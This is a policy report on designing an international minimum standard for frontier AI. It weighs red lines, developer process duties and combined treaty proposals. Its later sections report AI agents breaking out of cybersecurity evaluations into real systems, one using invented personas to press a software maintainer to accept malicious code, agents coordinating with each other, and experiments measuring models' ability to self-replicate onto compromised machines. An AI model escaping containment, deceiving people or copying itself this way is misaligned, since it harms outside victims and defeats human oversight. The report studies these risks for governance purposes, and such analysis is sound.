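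During OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reporting duty limited to released products might not have covered this incident. A developer would be in breach if it knew of a serious incident and reported it late, falsely or not at all. But developers would still decide how closely to monitor their models, so those that monitor less would find fewer incidents to report.

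Outside checking is the weakest part of the Seoul text. Companies promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders are involved. Developers that signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". A stronger minimum standard would require developers to admit qualified evaluators and show them records, and would treat refusal as a breach. A developer could still release a model after a damning report unless another rule prevented it.

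### Limits that science cannot yet set

The main argument for requiring only procedures, at least for now, is that nobody knows where to set capability limits. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report proposes letting companies design their own risk management, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it, and giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

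Experts' views on thresholds support part of the case for process duties. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Most thought that thresholds need a justification, but they didn't agree on what a good one would be, and the researchers concluded that reliable methods for estimating the risks were lacking. Most agreed that a company should disclose any breach of a threshold, but they didn't agree on what else it should do. This is close to the process position, in which the duty to report comes before a rule about what must follow. The survey is now two years old, and it did not directly ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool.

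Measurement is also poor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature" in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a test's prompts can change a system's score significantly, and they quote the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* concludes that this uncertainty makes it unclear which binding requirements a country needs.

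A list of forbidden capabilities may also be incomplete. Anderljung and colleagues point out that researchers keep finding abilities that a model's developer did not predict, sometimes after release, when someone gives the model new tools or trains it further. A general duty to look for dangerous abilities can cover those that no negotiator thought of. I think this is the stronger half of the argument from uncertainty, because it would still hold if tests became much more accurate.

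The weaker half of the argument proves less than its supporters want. Uncertainty about where to set a threshold is a reason to distrust precise numbers, but a government can still choose a cautious number and revise it. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, recommends this in *AI risk thresholds*, arguing that radiology and food safety also began with expert consensus where data were scarce. Immature tests are a problem for both red lines and process duties, because a test that cannot show whether a model has crossed a government's line also cannot show whether it has crossed the developer's own threshold.

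### Rules that can keep up

Procedures are easier to update than fixed limits. Changing a limit written into a treaty's main text may require every party's consent, but frameworks can be revised without amending a duty to keep them current. The Seoul companies reserved the right to revise their approaches, as long as they published the changes and their reasons. Anna Makanju, then a vice-president of OpenAI, specifically praised this emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science."

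The pace of change in AI gives some support to the case for process duties. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposed treaty whose parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its limit on training compute. Other researchers cited in the same review think such limits may need revision every couple of months, and few diplomatic conferences could revise them that often.

But a prohibition doesn't have to put its numbers in the treaty. A technical body could revise them, as an organiser of the Global Call suggested, and the EU's AI Act already lets officials revise its compute threshold. The advantage of procedures is therefore smaller than it looks. It also carries a risk, because a developer that can tighten its threshold in a month can loosen it just as quickly, perhaps because a competitor has released something better. Having to publish the reasons makes this embarrassing,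 which may or may not be enough to deter the developer.

### What an inspector can prove

Proving that a document is missing is much easier than proving that a model has a forbidden ability. An inspector doesn't need to run the model to check whether the developer published a framework by the deadline, or to establish a breach when the test report is dated after the release.

To enforce a ban on a capability, an inspector has to get the model to display it. A failed attempt proves little, since a better prompt or an extra tool might have worked, and even a successful one can lead to argument over whether the answer went beyond what a textbook offers. The inspector may also need deep access to the model, which Chatham House thinks China could not accept if it exposed confidential weights. A rule about documents avoids most of these disputes, so rivals who distrust each other may find it easier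 to agree to.

A breach of a process duty is easiest to prove when a required document is missing and harder when the document is false. To show that a developer hid a bad result, an inspector would need internal records or a whistleblower. A secret model is harder still to detect, because nobody outside the developer knows that a report on it is due. Complete files are also only a proxy for safety. They show that the developer did the work, and perhaps what it found, but the danger depends on the model.

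### Learning from near misses

Reports could also give governments the knowledge they need to set limits later. Wong made this case on 28 October 2026 at a leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, as AsiaOne reported in *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He pointed out that the world's knowledge of frontier model safety comes from the models' developers, although governments and businesses also see failures when they use the models. Many of those failures cause no harm and trigger no existing duty to report.

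His model is aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Under the pilot scheme, interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then exchange it securely. They would find out what works before considering a wider framework. After enough reports, a regulator might learn, for example, that models often break out of one kind of test environment, and could then ban its use based on that experience.

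Even rivals may see some value in this. In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, Curi reported. Discussing notification falls far short of a duty to notify, but neither country would have to stop developing anything to follow such a procedure.

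The comparison with aviation is limited because airlines could recover from each crash and learn from it, but society might not be able to do the same after a pandemic or the escape of a self-copying system. Near misses help only if they come before the disaster and resemble it, which isn't guaranteed. The argument for learning first is therefore weakest for the irreversible harms that supporters of red lines stress.

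### Sovereignty and the laws already in place

Process duties require governments to give up less authority than red lines do. Under OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the standards would not be licences or approval requirements, and national governments would decide "whether and how" to put them into law, according to the passages that Constantin (2026) quotes in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. The company compares this with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority. The OECD's reporting framework also lets each country fit its response to its own laws.

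An international minimum standard would have to oblige every party to impose the process duties, leaving only the method to national choice. If each government could decline the duties, the standard would not set an international minimum. A binding standard would still limit sovereignty less than a ban on certain capabilities, because no foreign body could declare a country's best model illegal.

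Supporters add that much of the work is already done. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI, and the EU has its code of practice. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI wrote one framework to address both California's law and the EU code, so their requirements must overlap a good deal. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, sees the state laws as groundwork for a US-led global framework. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, thinks countries with different approaches to regulation can still find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

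Overlap with existing laws makes a minimum standard easy to join, but it may also limit how much the standard achieves. A company that already files a framework in California and the EU would change little if a treaty required it to do so. The gain would come from extending the requirement to developers elsewhere, above all in China, and from making it harder for California and the EU to repeal their laws.

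### A dangerous model with its papers in order

A duty only to test does not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous system, and the main objection to process duties is that adding the other steps may not stop it either. The developer in the example set its threshold at a tenfold increase in successes. Suppose its next model raises the number of novices who succeed from two in every hundred to 18. That is a ninefold increase, so no safeguard is required. The developer can publish the result, invite evaluators to confirm it, and, without breaking any rule, release a model that lets 16 more people in every hundred complete a task that stands in for weapons work.

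Critics saw the problem as soon as the companies had signed. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, called the commitments perhaps the best that anyone could have hoped for, short of all the companies adopting one specific policy. But it noted that they leave open the crucial questions of where the thresholds are and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It added that people had paid so little attention to existing frameworks that a company might publish a meaningless one without anybody noticing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, one of the groups behind the Global Call, similarly complained that the Paris Declaration lacked teeth.

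One reply is that outside review can expose a lax threshold. An evaluator who reads several frameworks will notice that one company tolerates a tenfold increase while its competitors tolerate only a doubling, and can say so publicly. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Outside review works only if the reviewer may criticise the threshold. A reviewer who may only check that the developer followed its own framework would have to pass the model with 18 successes. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Sharing that decision would address the problem earlier, when the thresholds are set.

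Another reply is to include substantive duties in the framework. The promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay too high is already one, and a law could also require reasonable thresholds and adequate safeguards. This would answer the objection directly, but somebody would have to decide what "reasonable" means, and a regulator who can reject a tenfold threshold is in effect setting the limit. The minimum standard would no longer consist only of process duties, and the regulator would face the same uncertainty that was supposed to justify them.

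Supporters also reply that the rules will tighten. Wong has called for an independent global body that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten the requirements, as Zaidi (2026) reported in *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the Beijing red lines two months before the Seoul summit, welcomed the companies' commitments as a step but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. Ziosi and colleagues want rules that go beyond California's law, with stronger evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

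Tightening depends on who has the power to do it. Nothing in the Seoul text obliges a company to lower a threshold, and a treaty without a review date or a body able to raise its requirements could stay at its starting level for decades. At least some developers now accept that procedures may not be enough. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

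## Combined proposals, and the case against any international floor

A developer that sets its own threshold can release a dangerous model without breaking a rule. Several proposals therefore have someone else set the threshold, while the developer must still test and report. The threshold then works as a red line, and the test reports show whether a model has reached it.

### Thresholds that developers do not set

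At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would define thresholds for severe AI risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. The Future Society was still asking for these thresholds in January 2025, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025).

These researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote guidance for any government or company that wants to draw red lines, but they draw none themselves. Their first draft covered only dangerous capabilities that people might misuse. After consulting other experts, they added slower harms, such as mass discrimination and economic disruption. Their definition of an intolerable risk now includes "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". That may suit a company's own framework, but it is too broad for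 an international floor, because governments disagree about which changes in values are unwelcome.

The advice on setting a threshold is more useful. One recommendation is to leave a margin of safety, because tests are noisy. In the earlier invented trial, 100 novices used a model to attempt a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Suppose a regulator wants no model on sale that would let more than 20 in every 100 novices succeed. If 14 succeed in the trial, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 22 in 100 (the usual 95 percent range for a sample of that size), so the model might still be over the limit. To be reasonably sure of staying under 20, the regulator would have to set the pass mark at 12.

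Raman and colleagues also want regulators to measure increases in risk against an appropriate base case. In the invented trial, the comparison group had only the internet, and two succeeded. If the comparison group could use last year's models instead, perhaps ten would succeed, and a new model with 12 successes would seem to add almost nothing. Each release could then pass as a minimal increase in risk over the one before, while the total risk kept rising.

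Ideally, a threshold would combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. But the researchers expect estimates for rare catastrophes to give a broad range instead of a single cutoff, and they consider a model's capability an imperfect substitute. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, set with help from experts, companies and the public.

The consequence of crossing a threshold depends on who adopts it. The Berkeley researchers start from the Seoul wording, under which a risk becomes intolerable unless the developer reduces it. They also cite a draft of the EU's code of practice, which asks developers to state when insufficient safeguards would lead them to stop developing or deploying a model. Under either text, a developer with good enough safeguards may continue. If a government adopts the threshold, however, the developer no longer picks the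 number.

### A treaty with the power to pause

Scholefield and colleagues recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would apply to any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of compute. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security (whether somebody could steal the weights, for example) and its corporate governance. An international network of public AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause in development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

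The design sensibly uses training compute, which is fairly easy to check, to determine which developers are audited, and leaves experts to decide which ones have to stop. Compute is easy to check because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, which makes it, in a phrase the review quotes, "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". It would be a poor basis for deciding who has to stop. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but this is only an observed pattern, and better algorithms keep weakening it. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the compute that developers spend improving a model after its main training run. If it doesn't count, a developer could end the main run just below the threshold, improve the model afterwards and avoid an audit.

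The proposals in the review would begin regulation at thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. They also differ on what should happen above the threshold. Under a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ operations, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Only the joint laboratory could have trained DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use levels of risk instead. Above a "tolerable" level, development would move to a joint laboratory, and above an "unacceptable" one it would stop until adequate safety and control mechanisms existed. In the EU, passing 10²⁵ operations brings a developer extra duties but no ban, so two agreements could set nearly the same threshold and impose very different rules.

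The conditional treaty sits between these. Its audits are process duties, and the power to pause turns a bad audit into a prohibition. This answers the main complaint about the Seoul commitments, that a company can report an alarming result and release the model anyway. But someone still has to define "unacceptable", and the institutes would have to agree on the definition. If the American institute passed a model and the French one failed it, the treaty would need a rule for whose verdict counts. The review's 2025 list of existing institutes includes no Chinese one, and the network could hardly pause a Chinese model unless China took part.

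### One narrow ban and a way to check it

A much smaller combination came before the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. France had called the meeting, the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The meeting followed several incidents that summer. OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by them over five days. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outsiders' real systems during similar tests.

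Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports three proposals from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The first was narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was systems that let states assess what frontier models can do and verify each other's commitments. The third was procedural, with common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of AI incidents that matter to global security.

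The biological weapons ban is a use red line, so it requires less of developers than a capability red line would. A company could release a model that greatly helps novices make biological weapons without breaking any rule. The ban also requires little of states, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any method. Because it requires so little, every country might accept it, but it would change little by itself.

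The verification would add more, although it doesn't quite fit the ban. Inspectors who assess a model learn what it *could* help someone do. To find out whether anyone is using AI to make a weapon, they would need to look at users' conversations and at laboratories. Capability assessments would suit a ban on releasing models above a certain level of uplift much better, but Amodei did not propose one. Perhaps a narrow ban is a way to get the inspectors in, and states could later agree on a stricter rule using the same tests. But a government that fears the stricter rule has reason to resist the inspections from the start.

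Other speakers asked for more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. A regulator that enforced this would be applying a conditional ban, with the burden of proof on the developer. But Altman mainly asked governments for shared standards, incident reporting and secure channels for warnings. Yoshua Bengio called for licences for frontier AI. A licensing system would also combine red lines with process duties, since a developer that failed the required tests would not be allowed to proceed.

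### What delay would cost

Opponents of a floor object to all of these designs, first because they could delay the benefits of AI. Suppose a model helps to find a drug that saves 50,000 lives a year. If a rule holds the model back for six months, 25,000 people die whom the drug would have saved. Because nobody can identify those people, officials are hardly ever blamed for delaying a cure, but they are blamed for disasters they allow, so they will tend to be too strict. An international floor would spread that error to every participating country and make it harder to correct.

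American officials have argued more generally for opportunity. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and urged governments not to approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said at the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global structure.

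This objection is strongest against capability red lines, because the knowledge needed to weaponise a virus overlaps with the knowledge needed to make a vaccine. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic had announced the discovery of a molecular machine that might prove useful in gene therapy. A strict enough limit on biological ability could keep models capable of such work from researchers. A duty to test takes weeks and money but leaves the ability in place, and a ban on making weapons with AI barely affects legitimate users. The argument from lost benefits is therefore a reason to prefer testing duties and weapons bans to capability limits. It is a reason to reject every floor only if even a few weeks of testing does more harm than it prevents, which seems unlikely for models that might help to cause a pandemic.

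### Rules that only the honest keep

A floor that nobody can verify may be worse than none. If two rivals promise to hold back and one secretly carries on, the honest one loses its lead and perhaps its means of defence. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made a version of this point after the November talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. He said American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that cyberattackers are using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

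How much this matters depends on what a state gives up by complying. A government that bans its best models while its rival cheats gives up a lot. If it instead makes its developers test their models and report incidents while its rival only pretends to, it loses some time and money but learns something about its own systems. Process duties can therefore survive a fair amount of cheating that a capability red line could not. The exception is a duty to share sensitive information, such as details of a newly found software flaw, because a dishonest partner could use the information and send nothing back.

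Supporters of compute limits reply that governments can at least keep track of chips. The United States acted on a similar belief in November, when it tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. But it is far easier for one government to deny chips to a rival than for two governments to open their data centres to each other. Controlling chips also would not stop a state from training a permitted model and then hiding what the model can do.

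### Who would gain from a floor

Critics also suspect that a floor would protect whoever is already ahead. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $2 million per model, they would add 0.2 percent to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion training a model, but 20 percent for one that spends $10 million. The larger company may welcome the rule for that reason. A joint laboratory raises the same worry in an extreme form, because it would give one institution a legal monopoly on the most powerful models.

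Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, brought a related concern to the Security Council. According to Xinhua, Delangue thinks the biggest risk is the "asymmetry of powerful AI", which leaves a handful of firms and governments far stronger than the rest. In the same speech, Delangue called for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents, and suggested making companies share full records of what their agents did. So a critic of concentrated power can still favour an international floor of process duties, if those duties make the leading companies more transparent instead of shutting out the others.

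A high threshold also protects small developers. If duties begin only at 10²⁵ operations, most companies will never be subject to them, whereas a threshold of 10²¹ would cover many more. Exempting small developers from capability red lines is harder to justify, because a small company's model could be just as dangerous as a large one's.

Countries fear that limits would fix their current positions in the AI race. A ceiling on compute would stop a country that is behind from catching up by building bigger models, and it would make the leaders' advantage permanent if they kept the models they already had. A Chinese official could reasonably see such a ceiling as another form of American chip controls. An American official may fear that the United States would obey the ceiling while China caught up. They can't both be right about who would benefit, but either fear is enough to keep a country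 out of an agreement. A shared duty to test raises much less of this difficulty because it leaves both countries free to continue development.

### Washington, Moscow and Beijing

The remaining objection is that these decisions belong to national governments. In a democracy, citizens can hold their government accountable for regulating AI badly, but no particular public can do the same to a treaty body. National rules also let countries try different approaches and copy what works, whereas a mistake in an international floor affects all of them at once.

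The United States applies this objection to any global governance of AI, whatever its content. Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump also opposed global rules that could control or stifle the technology, though he accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

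Russia's position leaves more room for regulation but hardly any for a floor. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that reducing the risks meant first ensuring human control over what AI does, that states should decide on those controls nationally, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). Consensus would give every participant a veto, so Russia could take part in years of talks and still block any common minimum, whether of prohibitions or procedures.

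The argument for national control is strongest for harms confined to one country. If a country lets employers use a biased hiring system, its own citizens suffer and can vote for a change. But they can't vote in a foreign country where a developer released a model that helped someone start a pandemic. Bengio told the Council that no country can contain the risks of frontier AI alone, and Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 next year. Even so, the sovereignty objection is stronger against capability red lines than against process duties.

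China is more open to international rules. It does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). In July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, and in Shenzhen he urged Trump to coordinate on preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

These statements are much vaguer about what AI developers must not do. According to 尚 and 谭, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Council for solidarity, equal attention to development and security, and AI that benefits humanity. Their account mentions no prohibition. "Human control" could mean a ban on systems that resist shutdown, or just a requirement that an official sign off on what a system does. China also gives up little by supporting governance through the UN while the United States refuses it. Beijing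 may well be sincere, but it hasn't had to choose between upholding a specific red line and allowing a Chinese company's best model.

The clearest prohibition that China's leadership has reportedly accepted concerns military use of AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This red line restricts use, so it would not prevent any developer from training or releasing anything. The public account of it also comes from only one side. According to EconoTimes, China's foreign ministry reported that Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", the White House's preferred name for AI, but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

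In September the two leaders had also agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The United States has therefore agreed with its main rival on a modest example of each kind of content, a prohibition and a procedure, while rejecting global governance altogether. It seems to object to the forum as much as to the content. Washington might be more likely to accept a floor that began as a bilateral deal than the same text from the UN, but other countries would have had little say in it.

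### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House thinks neither Washington nor Beijing wants an enforceable agreement, and argued in March 2026 that one would come only after a crisis. Unlike the other objections, this is a forecast about timing, and it could be right even if a floor is a good idea.

The events since then fit the forecast fairly well. AI agents broke out of their tests and attacked real companies, and on the day of the Security Council meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Governments responded with a high-level meeting and a bilateral channel, but the United States did not change its position on global rules. If Chatham House is right, these incidents were too small to change it. They may still have made cooperation on incidents easier. That would suggest that minor failures can lead to minor process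 duties, while prohibitions need a much bigger shock.

Waiting for that shock is a poor plan. The crisis might be one of the irreversible harms that a floor is supposed to prevent. Even a survivable crisis might not bring rivals together. If a Chinese model helped attackers shut down an American power grid, Washington might respond with sanctions instead of negotiations. Governments would probably also write rules against the disaster they had just seen. After a pathogen attack, they would limit biological uplift but might do nothing about systems that copy themselves.

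The forecast is also a reason to prepare. If political will lasts only a few weeks, diplomats can adopt an existing text far more easily than they can write a new one, and they will also need effective tests and inspectors. Incident reports would help them establish what had happened and whose system had caused it. Countries can start on the tests and reports now, without the United States if necessary, but a ban on dangerous capabilities that left out the United States would cover very few of the most capable models.

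## Can a prohibited capability be defined and tested?

Enforcing a ban on a dangerous capability requires being able to tell whether a model has it. Autonomous replication and weapons uplift are fair test cases for whether this is possible, because they appear on nearly every list of red lines and researchers have spent several years trying to measure them.

### What counts as a copy

The IDAIS statement from Beijing rules out any AI system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". People often shorten the sentence in a way that changes the rule. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes it once in full and once without "be able to" and "assistance", which turns a ban on the ability into a ban on the behaviour.

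The word "assistance" also matters. Suppose a criminal tells a model to spread across the internet and the model does so without further help. The short version allows this because a human explicitly approved the copying, but the full version prohibits it because it also requires human assistance. Neither version specifies whose approval counts, though a treaty would presumably not accept the criminal's.

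It is also unclear what a system has to reproduce. An AI agent consists of its weights, the software that runs them and a "harness", the program that lets the model use a computer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on risk testing, counts only a complete working replica on other machines, made without human supervision. IDAIS also includes new systems "of similar or greater abilities". Neither definition covers an agent that installs a much weaker model on a stranger's computer. A very loose definition would cover many commercial coding agents, which already divide up their work by starting other instances of themselves on their developer's own servers.

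### What replication tests have found

In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models 86 tasks that a self-copying system would need to manage, and concluded that none yet posed a credible threat. AISI tested newer models in the third quarter of 2025. Those models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves and keep their access, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. RepliBench measures the component skills separately. AISI explains that a model lacking some of them probably can't replicate, but one that has them all may still fail to combine them.

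*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models from before mid-2025. It gave the evidence on replication its weakest rating, "speculative", because the two studies it reviewed on the subject had opposing results.

Newer experiments have made that verdict out of date. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Air, Volkov and colleagues in May 2026, tested the whole sequence. The researchers told each model to break into a vulnerable computer and leave a working AI system running there. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse, Opus 4.5 in 16 percent, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 percent. OpenAI's models went from zero to 33 percent over a similar period. The Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights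 anyone can download, also reached 33 percent. In one demonstration, given a single instruction, it copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expect much smaller models to be able to do the same by the end of the year. Such a model might need days to double its numbers, but it could run on cheap household devices, so switching off one data centre would not stop it.

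All of this happened under easy conditions. The computers that Air and colleagues attacked had one weakness each and no further defences, and Zhou and Freeman removed some security steps, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes. Air's team also ordered the models to replicate, so it did not test whether they would do so unprompted. More realistic evidence may never come, because a fully realistic test would mean releasing a model onto other people's computers. Uuk and colleagues treat this as a limit on what responsible researchers can find out, and warn against taking it as evidence that models lack the ability.

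Whether Claude Opus 4.6 crosses a line on replication therefore depends on the wording.

| Possible wording | Does Opus 4.6 cross the line? |
|---|---|
| No system may copy itself without human permission | Not in these tests, because the researchers told it to make the copy |
| No system may be able to copy its own weights to another machine without help | Unknown, because the researchers had no access to Anthropic's weights and gave it Qwen's to install |
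| No system may be able to install a working model on a computer it has broken into | Yes, in 81 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse |
| No system may do this in more than three-quarters of all attempts | No, because it succeeded in 29 of 40 once refusals count as failures |
| No system may be able to do this on a well-defended network | Unknown, because the test computers had almost no defences |

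How refusals are scored matters even more for GPT-5.4, whose success rate falls from 33 to 15 percent when they count as failures. A regulator who wants to measure ability would exclude refusals, since a jailbreak might remove them, while one who cares about how the model behaves for ordinary customers would include them.

### Improvement when AI writes the code

"Improve itself" is harder to define than "copy itself". Fortune (2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Some of that code presumably helps to build the next Claude. Humans still approve and assist, so Anthropic can say it complies with the red line. But if its engineers spend as many hours on review as they used to, each line of code gets about an eighth of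 the review time it did before.

"Explicit approval" could mean that an engineer accepts every change, or that a manager agrees to a research plan and looks at the results a month later. The strict reading would make leading developers give up much of the speed they have gained, while the loose one would permit a fully automated laboratory in which one executive signs a form before each release. Anthropic's Jack Clark thinks each version of Claude could soon build the next without human involvement, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Even if that happened, a lawyer could argue that the people who supply the chips and electricity were assisting.

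OpenAI's own threshold avoids the word "approval" by measuring whether a generation of models is produced in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. This is more definite, but it would also cover a company that sped up for ordinary reasons, such as buying more computers, unless somebody could work out how much of the gain came from AI.

### Agents that left the test

In the summer of 2026, several models attacked real people and organisations during security tests. OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible, and the immediate damage was limited. Anthropic then searched its own records and on 30 July published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which describes how Claude models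 had gained access to the systems of three organisations.

AISI discovered its own case on 28 July and disclosed it a week later. It had run a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used several invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

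Nobody wants AI agents to do what AISI's agent did, but it is hard to say which Beijing red line it crossed. The line on cyberattacks concerns those that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the agent caused no such harm. The line on deception covers deceiving designers and regulators, but the agent deceived a software maintainer. The line on power seeking might apply if inventing people to win an argument counts as "unduly" increasing one's influence. An inspector could also point out that the line on cyberattacks prohibits the ability to do serious damage, and that a model able to break into Hugging Face might have done much worse in a hospital, but the developer would answer that the model had not done so.

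A rule would also have to specify which version of a model it covers. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' misuse filters and opened the internet connection, a combination that ordinary customers can't buy. Testing without filters indicates roughly what a thief could do with stolen weights, and testing with them indicates roughly what a customer could do. Both are reasonable to regulate, but a model might pass one test and fail the other.

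A ban on behaviour might excuse an attack that the model took for an exercise, but a ban on outcomes would not, and the harm to the victims would be the same either way. AISI does not yet know when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In Anthropic's cases, Claude had been falsely told that it was in a simulation without internet access.

### How much help is "substantial"?

The Beijing line on weapons prohibits systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". It doesn't specify which actors, or whether to measure the increase against a search engine or against last year's models. A clear explanation of a standard laboratory technique could help a novice a great deal but be of no use to a state weapons programme. The programme might benefit from a model that speeds up original research, which wouldn't help the novice.

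The answer also depends on what counts as "design." Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. The evidence that AI helps them do the laboratory work needed to make one is weaker.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest trial cited in this report of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices were randomly assigned to two groups. 77 could use AI models, and 76 had only the internet. They worked in a laboratory on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. Four people in the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the other group. The AI group did slightly better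 on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

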